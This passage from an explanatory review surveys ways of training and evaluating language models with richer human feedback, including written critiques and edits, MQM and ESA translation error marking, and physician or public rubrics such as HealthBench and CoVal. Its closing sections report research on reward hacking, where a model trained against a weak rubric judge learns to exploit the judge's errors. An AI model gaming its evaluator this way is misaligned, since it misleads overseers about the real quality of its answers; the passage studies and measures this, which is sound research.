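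The feedback and edit models also need to be large. Versions with eight billion parameters, trained without reinforcement learning, lowered Nemotron's Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 83.9.

None of these experiments shows whether human feedback is better than model feedback of the same length. The closest comparison is in the last two rows of the table, where the drafting model does the editing both times. It scored 85.4 with feedback from the model trained on human examples and 84.6 with its own. The margins for these scores overlap too, and its own feedback was four to five times as long. The researchers also never gave the edit model human-written feedback in these tests, so the results measure a model's imitation of human feedback.

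Imitating people may not always produce the most useful feedback. The paper includes feedback from both the drafting model and the trained model on a literature review about AI in patient care. The drafting model's feedback is that the citations are fictional, which would be a serious fault if true. One piece of feedback from the trained model is praise for the formatting of the citations, and another is a request for a shorter review with more about the challenges of AI.

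### More drafts, feedback and edits

The researchers then generated more text at each stage. When there were several drafts or edits, a reward model trained on preference labels chose the final answer. These are the Arena Hard scores:

| What increases from 2 to 16 | Score with 2 | Score with 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, with no feedback or editing | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| Drafts, each with feedback and an edit | 89.0 | 90.2 |
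| Useful pieces of feedback per draft | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Edits per set of feedback | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Much of the model's feedback only described the draft. The researchers estimated that about two in ten pieces were useful, meaning that they contained some criticism. This is not surprising, because NVIDIA had asked people how helpful an answer was, not what to change. Many of the human examples therefore assess the answer without suggesting improvements. One evaluator, for example, rated the wedding answer mostly helpful and only praised it.

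To get 16 useful pieces of feedback, the researchers generated 64 and ranked them by how often they contained "However", "improve", "lack", "benefit" or "but". This ranking favors criticism, whether or not it is correct. In NVIDIA's example, which ranks 16 pieces of feedback on the distance to the Sun, the top piece contains three of the keywords but wrongly criticizes "93 million miles" for lacking a unit of measurement. Another piece correctly gives the closest and farthest distances but contains only one keyword, so it isn't among the top three that the edit model receives.

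Using eight drafts, with 16 useful pieces of feedback for each, raised the score to 91.0. Wang and colleagues estimate that this requires about as much text as generating 16 drafts, but that seems too low. Eight drafts with 64 pieces of feedback each make 512 pieces, or about 224,000 characters at the average length of the human feedback. Sixteen answers of Nemotron's average length on MT Bench have about 35,000 characters. Feedback is quick to generate in parallel, so the user's wait grows much less than the amount of computation.

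Finally, the researchers replaced the reward model with NVIDIA's newer Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Select, which was also trained on preferences. This raised the score to 92.7 as of March 5, 2025, compared with 92.3 for DeepSeek R1 and 90.4 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The lead over R1 is within the margin of error. The 1.7-point gain comes from better choices among finished answers, not from better feedback. The researchers made this change after seeing their first results on the same test, and they don't report a score for using the new model to choose among unedited drafts.

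By September 2025, the best models were scoring above 90 on Arena Hard and the benchmark had a harder second version, so the score of 92.7 is mainly of historical interest.

A small human evaluation had results in the same direction as Arena Hard. Three in-house evaluators compared the full system's answer with Nemotron's ordinary answer to each of 50 general requests. On the 44 requests where no evaluator found both answers invalid, the system's answer was better in 16 cases, about the same in 21 and worse in 7. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

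The researchers also fine-tuned models on the system's final answers to about 22,000 requests, so the models could answer well without the extra steps. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but it learned from answers that the stronger Nemotron had drafted. Nemotron's own gain, from 85.0 to 88.4, is better evidence that feedback, editing and selection together produced answers worth training on. As in the earlier experiments on revised answers, the model kept part of the improvement when it answered without feedback.

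### Later uses of the feedback

NVIDIA says it used the feedback, edit and selection models, among others, to create a public training dataset of 30 million examples. In 2026, other researchers used HelpSteer3's human critiques to train reward models, as Li and colleagues did with their checklists. *PReMISE* (2026) lists 21 judging criteria for HelpSteer3, including that code should run as written and that an answer should omit unnecessary content.

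An earlier reuse of the feedback tests more directly whether it contains something that preference labels don't. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converted the feedback into short principles, each with a yes or no. For example, feedback that code needs more inline comments becomes "includes inline comments: no". The language model that extracted the principles had to cite the words in the feedback that supported each one. The researchers dropped principles about general helpfulness, which the feedback's fixed opening had produced in large numbers. They also dropped any principle that an answer only partly satisfied or that lacked a close match in every other evaluator's feedback. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000.

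They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. It scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench. The score-only HelpSteer3-Preference model, trained on labels for the same requests and answers, scored 78.5 and 68.9. Like the checklist methods, this method uses the content of human feedback without training the model to imitate the wording, which may explain why it outperformed training on labels when the 2024 justifications did not.

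Part of the advantage came from testing the model with a principle suited to each category of question. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every question instead, the scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9. The model still beat the one trained on labels, but its lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0.

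## Marked errors with a type and a severity

HelpSteer3's editors had to work out from several sentences of feedback which words to change. Evaluators can also mark the faulty words and label each error with a type and a severity. This format is most developed in machine translation, where a mistake is often a single word and the evaluator can check it against the source text. However, training on marked passages began with a simpler task.

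### Highlights as training constraints

In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a classifier to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. The classifier gives every word a weight and classifies a review as favorable if the weights of its words add up to a positive total. Each label covers a whole review, so any of several hundred words could be the reason for it.

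To narrow this down, one of the researchers went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that best supported each label, such as "the romance was enchanting". They called these highlights rationales, although nobody wrote any reasons. For each highlight, software made a copy of the review without that phrase. The classifier then had to be less sure about the copy than about the original:

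y (w·x − w·v) ≥ µ

Here x stands for the words of the review, v for the words of the copy and w for the weights. The label y is 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, and µ is the smallest acceptable drop in confidence. Because the classifier only adds up weights, the words lost by removing the highlight must together contribute at least µ toward the right label. Training penalized violations of a constraint rather than forbidding them, which limited the damage from poor highlights.

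With the largest training set, the constraints raised accuracy on 200 test reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, so the classifier made about a third fewer errors.

Four people also highlighted a smaller set of reviews, and they differed mainly in thoroughness. The most thorough marked 11.4 phrases per review and the least thorough 5.0. The most thorough person's highlights overlapped 80% of the least thorough person's, but only 40% overlapped in the other direction. A few highlights were ambiguous. One person marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as evidence for a favorable review, and another marked part of the same passage as evidence for an unfavorable one. A reader may therefore need to know how the evaluator interpreted a highlighted passage.

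### Scoring a translation by its errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European Union research projects, asks for that information. Evaluators highlight each error in a translation and choose its category and severity from fixed lists. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it at Google for general translation, with these main categories:

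| Category | Errors it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistranslation, added or omitted content, text left untranslated |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Terms that do not fit the context or that change within the text |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for names, dates, times, currency, addresses or telephone numbers |

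There are also categories for errors in the source text, for "other" errors, and for "non-translation", which means text too garbled to separate into individual errors.

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. Readers would notice a minor error, but it wouldn't mislead them. Evaluators can also record a personal preference as neutral. A major error adds 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error adds 1, and a neutral remark adds 0. The exceptions are minor punctuation errors, which add 0.1, and non-translation, which adds 25. A segment is usually one or a few sentences, and evaluators mark at most five errors in each, so scores range from 0 (perfect) to 25.

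In an invented example, a system translates the German sentence "Die alte Brücke wurde 1932 eröffnet und erst 1950 gestrichen" as "The bridge was opened in 1932 , and not cancelled until 1950." The German means that the old bridge opened in 1932 and was not painted until 1950. The verb "streichen" can mean either "paint" or "cancel", and the system used the wrong meaning.

| Marked text | Category | Severity | Points |
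|---|---|---|---|
| "cancelled" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "alte" (old), in the source | Accuracy: omission | Minor | 1 |
| The space before the comma | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1. Suppose that a second evaluator considers the omission major, which gives 10.1, and a third overlooks it, which gives 5.1. The segment's score is the average, 7.1. All three evaluators found the mistranslation, but the highest score is about twice the lowest because they treated a single omission differently.

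Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and the ranking stayed stable when they resampled the data. The weights do not measure how much an error harms readers.

### Experts against crowd workers

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to ten sets of translations per language pair from the 2020 competition, including translations by people. They also asked crowd workers and a separate group of professionals to rate the same segments on a plain scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the resulting ranks:

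| Translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

For Chinese to English, the WMT ranking was somewhat the reverse of the MQM ranking. Human B came last of the nine translations WMT ranked but second under MQM. Human P is a deliberately free paraphrase, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

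The comparison with WMT involves several differences at once, however. WMT's Chinese-to-English raters were crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference translation rather than the Chinese source, while its English-to-German raters included researchers and translators. The two groups that used the 0-to-6 scale make a fairer comparison. Professionals using only that scale ranked every human translation above every machine translation, as MQM did. Most of the correction to the rankings therefore seems to come from expertise rather than from marking errors.

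Marked errors also show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. In English-to-German translation, mistranslation accounted for more than half of the machines' penalty points. Punctuation made up a fifth of all marked errors but under 2% of the machines' points. Human translators lost more points than machines for adding content, perhaps because they put fluency first. The system from Tohoku University and its partners was about average in fluency but the best machine in accuracy, and its developers could not have learned that from a single score.

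### A faster protocol

MQM needs trained experts, who are slow and expensive. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, ESA, that drops MQM's error categories. An evaluator marks each error as minor or major, then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible.

The evaluator's own score replaces the point formula, which has two weaknesses. The formula penalizes long segments, because a text twice as long with the same error rate loses twice as many points. It can also count one mistake twice. In one of the researchers' examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb for entering data. German splits this verb form into two parts, so the evaluator marked two places for one mistake but still gave the sentence 70%.

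Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA and MQM on 13 sets of English-to-German translations. The typical evaluator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Both protocols put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM data. When the researchers calculated scores from the ESA error marks instead of using the evaluators' 0-to-100 scores, the order matched WMT's less well. Marking errors seems to help rank systems partly by preparing the evaluator to give a better overall score.

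WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs in 2025 and MQM for two, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs, a large change from the 2020 data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. Automatic measures had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but human evaluators ranked it considerably lower.

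For 2026, WMT switched to a contrastive version of ESA, in which evaluators see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten English-to-Japanese translations of each text. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, since evaluators read the source less often. The average gap between two evaluators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. A translation's score dropped by only about half a point when a stronger one was on the same screen.

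In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, evaluators marked fewer errors with three translations on screen, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9. The researchers had expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help evaluators find it in the others. Evaluators' scores became more consistent, but it isn't clear that they marked a larger share of the errors.

The marks also serve as data for automatic error detection. Google trained the detector in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) on human MQM spans, and WMT (2026) asked participants to predict the spans and severities from the contrastive evaluation. *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes an entry that had to sort segments into faulty and error-free ones. Because the protocol had changed, its developers could not know whether the new human marks would resemble those of earlier years, so they looked for a system that depends little on the exact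 cutoff.

### Agreement on what to mark

Evaluators agree on marks much less than on rankings. In 2024, Kocmi and colleagues asked their MQM evaluators to repeat the task two months later. Evaluators marked text that overlapped with their own earlier marks only 29.3% of the time, even though a single shared character counted as overlap. This fell to 11.6% when the severity and category also had to match.

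These numbers are hard to interpret because evaluators decide both whether there is an error and where it starts and ends, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. Two people who see the same fault may mark different words. Thoroughness also varies even more than it did for the film reviews. On the same German translations, WMT's MQM evaluators marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the MQM evaluators in the 2024 study marked 0.53. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the different groups of evaluators.

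The overall scores vary in reliability too. In WMT's 2025 data, the correlation between evaluators' scores was lowest for English to Maasai, at 0.17, and highest for English to Egyptian Arabic, at 0.96. Neither the time evaluators spent nor the number of errors they marked predicted the correlation.

Missed errors are a large part of the problem. As an attention check in the 2024 study, software replaced part of some translations with random words, turning "postponed the meeting again yesterday" into "postponed the meeting squirrels tense". MQM evaluators marked the nonsense 76% of the time and ESA evaluators 56%. But ESA evaluators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, so many probably noticed the damage without marking it.

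In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), professional translators reviewed and corrected error marks made earlier by themselves, a colleague or an automatic system. The marks improved, mostly because the translators found errors that the first pass had missed. A mark is therefore fairly good evidence of an error, but a passage may be unmarked only because nobody checked it closely.

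### From marks to rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback has the problem that Zaidan and colleagues had with film reviews, because one number has to cover a long text with good and bad parts. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for different types of error in answers to long-form questions. One looks at each phrase for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent content. Another checks each sentence for factual errors, and a third judges whether the whole answer is complete. The total reward for answer y to request x is a weighted sum:

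R(x, y) = Σ_k w_k Σ_j R_k(x, y, j)

Here k is the type of error, j counts the phrases, sentences or whole answers that reward model k scores, and w_k is the weight of that type. The language model receives each part of the reward at the end of the text it applies to. (In training, a further term keeps the model close to its starting point.)

Suppose an answer has two sentences and the second gives the wrong year for the bridge. If a sound sentence scores 1, a faulty one scores −1, and the weight is 0.5, the factual reward is 0.5 after the first sentence and −0.5 after the second. The rewards sum to zero, but the training algorithm still receives a separate one for each sentence, so the penalty is tied to the faulty sentence. A single preference reward would arrive only at the end of the answer.

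In human evaluation, answers from the model trained this way contained fewer errors than those from a model trained with a single preference reward. The method relies on the separate reward models, which are less reliable when evaluators miss errors. If evaluators overlook a false sentence, the factual reward model learns to score similar sentences as correct.

Marked spans can also guide rewriting. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, evaluators marked about five disliked passages per answer and ticked reasons for each. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote its answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. Each version and the next formed a preference pair, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs in which the two versions differ by one targeted change.

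The researchers trained the same Llama model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results:

| Training pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No training | 1383 |
| Evaluator's choice between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Original answer and the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1634 |

The 169-point gap between ordinary choices and step-by-step rewrites corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. The small advantage of separate steps over one full rewrite could be due to chance. None of the models learned from rewrites made without feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evaluators' marks from the effect of rewriting itself.

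### Span, reason and fix

A mark with a category leaves the model to work out the correction. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used feedback with three fields: the faulty span, the reason it is wrong and a suggested fix. For the first bridge summary, these could be "1923", "the article says the bridge opened in 1932" and "change the year to 1932".

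The span limits the edit, so the revising model is less likely to rewrite sound sentences. The model can use the reason to decide what to check, including whether the same mistake affects another sentence. The fix supplies a replacement year, but a model that receives only the fix will repeat any mistake in it. If the model also has the reason, it can compare the suggested year with the article.

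GPT-4 wrote the feedback that Wadhwa and colleagues used to train smaller models, so their results concern the format and not human feedback. Their system first uses a separate detector to find sentences that the source document does not support. A second model writes the three fields for each of these sentences, and a third revises the summary. The table shows how often the revision was more faithful to the source than the original, on two sets of summaries:

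| Method | Llama 3 (8B), trained | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction to improve consistency | 11%, 6% | 13%, 6% |
| Written feedback without a detector | 1%, 0% | 25%, 21% |
| Detector, then a general instruction | 9%, 3% | 19%, 19% |
| Detector, then feedback with three fields | 17%, 14% | 21%, 18% |

Llama needed both the detector and the written feedback. Without the detector it almost never improved a summary, apparently because it could not find the errors on its own. Once the detector had found them, the feedback clearly helped. GPT-4 gained little from the feedback after detection by this measure, but it gained significantly on another measure of consistency. The comparison tests the three fields together, so it can't show which one matters most.

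### Faults that do not fit a span

Translation evaluation has workarounds for omissions. MQM evaluators highlight the missing content in the source, as with "alte" above, and ESA provides a "missing" tag. An answer to an open question often has no source text to mark. A tag could record that something is missing, but someone would still have to write what it is. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by judging completeness over the whole answer.

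Other faults are spread across the text. A condescending tone may come from many small choices, none of them wrong on its own, and an argument can fail because its third paragraph contradicts its first. Evaluators of general answers seem to respond by marking more text. The highlights in CH-Wang and colleagues' data average about 80 words, while a translation error can be a single verb. Longer highlights make it harder to tell which words to change.

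Even in translation, counting errors can favor text that is merely correct. Literary texts received the highest scores at WMT in 2025. This may partly be because the organizers had not selected them for difficulty, as they had the news, speech and social media texts, but the organizers also suggest that evaluators who look for errors may give high scores to a translation that misses the author's voice. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) criticizes MQM and ESA for their emphasis on accuracy, where machines now outperform the human reference. It compares three sets of evaluations of the same systems. By error points, the human reference came first in one set, Claude 3.5 in another, and a system from the company Dubformer in the third.

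Fixed categories also can't include a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Freitag and colleagues added "non-translation" only after a pilot. By 2025, some of the language models at WMT were copying the source text or answering in the wrong language, and the guidelines for contrastive ESA have explicit rules for wrong-language output and invented content. In the 2020 data, evaluators put at most 0.5% of errors under "other". That could mean the list was nearly complete, but evaluators may also have forced unfamiliar errors into the nearest category. ESA avoids this problem by not asking for a type. Researchers can sort the marks later, but they have to guess what the evaluator objected to.

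## Experts and the public writing scoring criteria

MQM uses the same error categories and weights for every translation. The criteria for a good answer to an open question vary by request, so some projects have people write a separate list for each one.

Suppose a user writes that her father has had chest pain for 20 minutes and asks whether to give him an antacid. An evaluator reads one answer and comments, "It never says to call emergency services." Reworded as "Tells the user to call emergency services now", the comment becomes a criterion that applies to every answer to this request, including answers from future models. Whether an answer meets it is a yes-or-no question that a language model can often answer. The criterion can also carry points, so that an answer loses more points for omitting this advice than for a clumsy sentence. It also covers an omission, which evaluators can't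 highlight in the answer.

The comment did have the advantage of describing an actual fault. People who write criteria before seeing any answers have to guess what will go wrong, so they probably won't include a criterion against, for example, an invented telephone number for a heart clinic.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well models respond to health questions. According to HLTH (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It has 5,000 simulated conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, almost ten on average and 48,562 in total. TechRound reports that a criterion is worth up to 10 points. A criterion that describes something harmful carries a penalty instead.

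GPT-4.1 checks each criterion separately and decides only whether the answer meets it. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, describe how these decisions become a score:

s = Σ_k w_k g_k / Σ_k max(w_k, 0)

Here w_k is the number of points for criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator counts only the positive points. An invented list for the chest pain request could work like this:

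| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Says that the pain could be a heart attack | 6 | Met | Met |
| Says that the father should rest | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests waiting to see if an antacid helps | −9 | Not met | Met |

The positive points add up to 20. Answer A scores 16/20 = 0.80, and answer B scores (6 + 4 − 9)/20 = 0.05. An answer that only recommended trying the antacid would score −0.45. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as 0.

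OpenAI also had physicians check some of the same answers to compare GPT-4.1 with them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro F1 is the average of the separate F1 scores for "met" and "not met" (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would agree with them in 77% of cases but have a macro F1 of only 0.44.

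GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with figures between 55% and 75% for both. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for a single physician, but not a very dependable grader, because physicians themselves disagreed on whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Only two physicians graded most cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 of these judgments. Physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation and the choice of criterion 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained by either. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as in clear cases. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variance. The judgments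 cover just 34 criteria that many conversations share, so they provide little evidence of how well GPT-4.1 checks the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

### How current models score

Flathers and colleagues tested 20 models in August 2026 on the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health, averaging the scores from three grading models. Five models scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close to rank reliably: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K2.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176. The best score on the 119 conversations that are also in OpenAI's harder subset was only 0.415, so the benchmark can still measure improvement.

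Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored slightly below an earlier model from the same company. The three graders ranked the 20 models almost identically but differed in strictness, so scores from different graders are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored answers about 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI has since built related tests. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers clinicians' work. Becker's reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians and 48.1 outside it. Answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a third benchmark, which more than 80 mental health experts helped develop.

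### CoVal: criteria from the public

Physicians will mostly agree that a possible heart attack calls for an ambulance, but there is no comparable expertise on how a model should discuss universal basic income. For its collective alignment work, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people for their views on such requests and compared them with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

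*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria from this study into a public dataset. The participants came from 19 countries, and each saw up to 20 synthetic requests. For each request, they first ranked four answers that a model had written to represent different points of view. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. Nobody else saw these added criteria, so each has only its writer's rating.

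Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unusable entries, such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. The full version of the dataset keeps all of them, an average of 15.4 criteria per request. For the core version, a language model reworded the criteria so that all were positive and merged those that repeated an idea. It then selected up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request, and people reviewed the process. About 95% of requests have four criteria.

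In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This favors criteria with more ratings, but one person's high rating can still outweigh lower ratings from many people. For example, a ready-made criterion with an average rating of 4 from 16 people has a weight of 4 × 2 = 8, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 has a weight of 10.

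The full list contains some conflicting criteria that the core list leaves out. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion to avoid moral or religious commentary and another to include relevant Islamic context, so no answer can get every point. The core list has neither, but it does require the answer to mention gender equality, although another criterion on the full list was to discuss only the economic advantages. For a request from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without being sued, the full list requires both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone, and the core list requires neither.

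Dropping conflicting criteria makes a full score achievable, but it removes some of the questions people disagreed on most. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

### Predicting people's choices

To test whether the lists predict preferences, Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with 982 people, 297 of them new. It covered 140 of the requests, and participants ranked three answers to each: the favorite from the first study, a version that a model had rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only for general helpfulness and clarity.

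When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, matching it on 76% of pairs with the core lists and 75% with the full lists, which were almost four times as long. Participants often disagreed, so no single score could predict all their choices, and averaging removes much of that disagreement.

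One of the three answers had been rewritten to try to satisfy the criteria, so the result may partly reflect a preference for those rewrites. For the four original answers in the first study, the scores matched the group's ranking on only 61% of pairs with the full lists and 58% with the core lists, even though participants had read those answers before writing their criteria. The two studies used different sets of answers, so the figures are not directly comparable.

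The lists also show why one response scored higher than another, which a ranking can't. In one request, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5's thinking version met all four core criteria, and its chat version met two. The chat version didn't encourage the parent to express unconditional love, and it didn't provide three conversation starters and a short script. A developer who thinks the model shouldn't promote unconditional love as a norm can remove that criterion and check whether the thinking version still scores higher.

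### Rubrics as rewards

Because a rubric produces a number, reinforcement learning can use it in place of a reward model's score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI on medical and scientific questions. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o mini judged them against a list for that question, and GRPO made the high-scoring answers more likely. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

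r = Σ_k w_k c_k / Σ_k w_k

Here c_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, and their c_k is 1 if the answer avoids the mistake. If an answer meets one of two essential criteria and the only important one, and avoids the only pitfall, its reward is (1 + 0.7 + 0.9)/(1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.9) = 0.72.

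In another version, GPT-4o mini read the whole list and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. This worked best overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 score given without a list, it improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than using a separate list for each.

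*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar weighted sum as the general form of rubric rewards. Rubrics are most appealing where no program can check the answer, but they can also supplement a program. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which training on both rubric rewards and program-checked rewards was better than training on either alone.

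### Human and model-written lists

Language models wrote most of Gunjal and colleagues' lists, since experts' lists are scarce. HealthBench already had lists by physicians, so the researchers could compare the two on the same conversations. They trained on about 3,500 conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10, no list | 23.9% |
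| Score from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written list, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' list | 34.8% |
| Model-written list, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' lists and the best model-written lists did about equally well. The 1.1-point gap means little, because a later experiment with apparently the same setup as the last row gave 37.2%. The test used physicians' criteria, which should, if anything, have favored the model trained on the physicians' lists.

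Human knowledge may still be necessary, because a reference answer already contains what a good answer should say and the model only had to turn it into a list. When the model wrote lists without a reference answer, they worked hardly better than comparing answers directly with the reference.

A model may also copy a question's mistakes into its scoring criteria. One of the science questions asks how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, could affect solubility. An expert would probably have caught the error, but the model-written rubric offers 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers change solubility, the same as for discussing the chemical properties of the substances involved.

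Removing the pitfalls from the model-written lists did not change the HealthBench score at all. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to generate because someone has to anticipate a model's most common or serious mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

Other evidence supports having people at least revise the lists of criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, compares human-revised rubrics with rubrics from three language models on 200 examples. The scoring patterns were broadly similar, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter, apparently because people had tightened criteria that were too permissive or vague.

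Training a model on criteria from experts can be inexpensive once the criteria exist. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 321 requests, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and the judging cost around $12. The average score on 81 other requests rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But *Autorubric* also used those 81 requests to choose the best of ten saved versions of the model, so the true gain is probably smaller.

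### Gaming the judge

A model trained on a rubric learns whatever raises its score, including ways to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by training the same Qwen model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that a reference panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

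With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

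GPT-4o mini was also the judge in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, both for training and for scoring HealthBench, so some of their improvement may come from exploiting the judge's errors. This is less of a concern for the gain on multiple-choice science questions.

The judges made three kinds of error, each about a third of the total. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the chest pain example, a judge might give full credit for "Tells the user to call emergency services and not to drive to the hospital" when the answer includes only the first half. Splitting this into two criteria would probably make it easier to judge. Better wording can't prevent every error, though, since both judges made the three kinds of error in nearly the same proportions.

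Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers after seeing the rubric, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. If training works, these answers become more likely because the model has learned to do what the rubric asks. With the weak judge, this likelihood and the panel's scores stopped improving at about the same time, while the training reward kept rising.

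### Satisfying the list and answering badly

A stronger judge can't compensate for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

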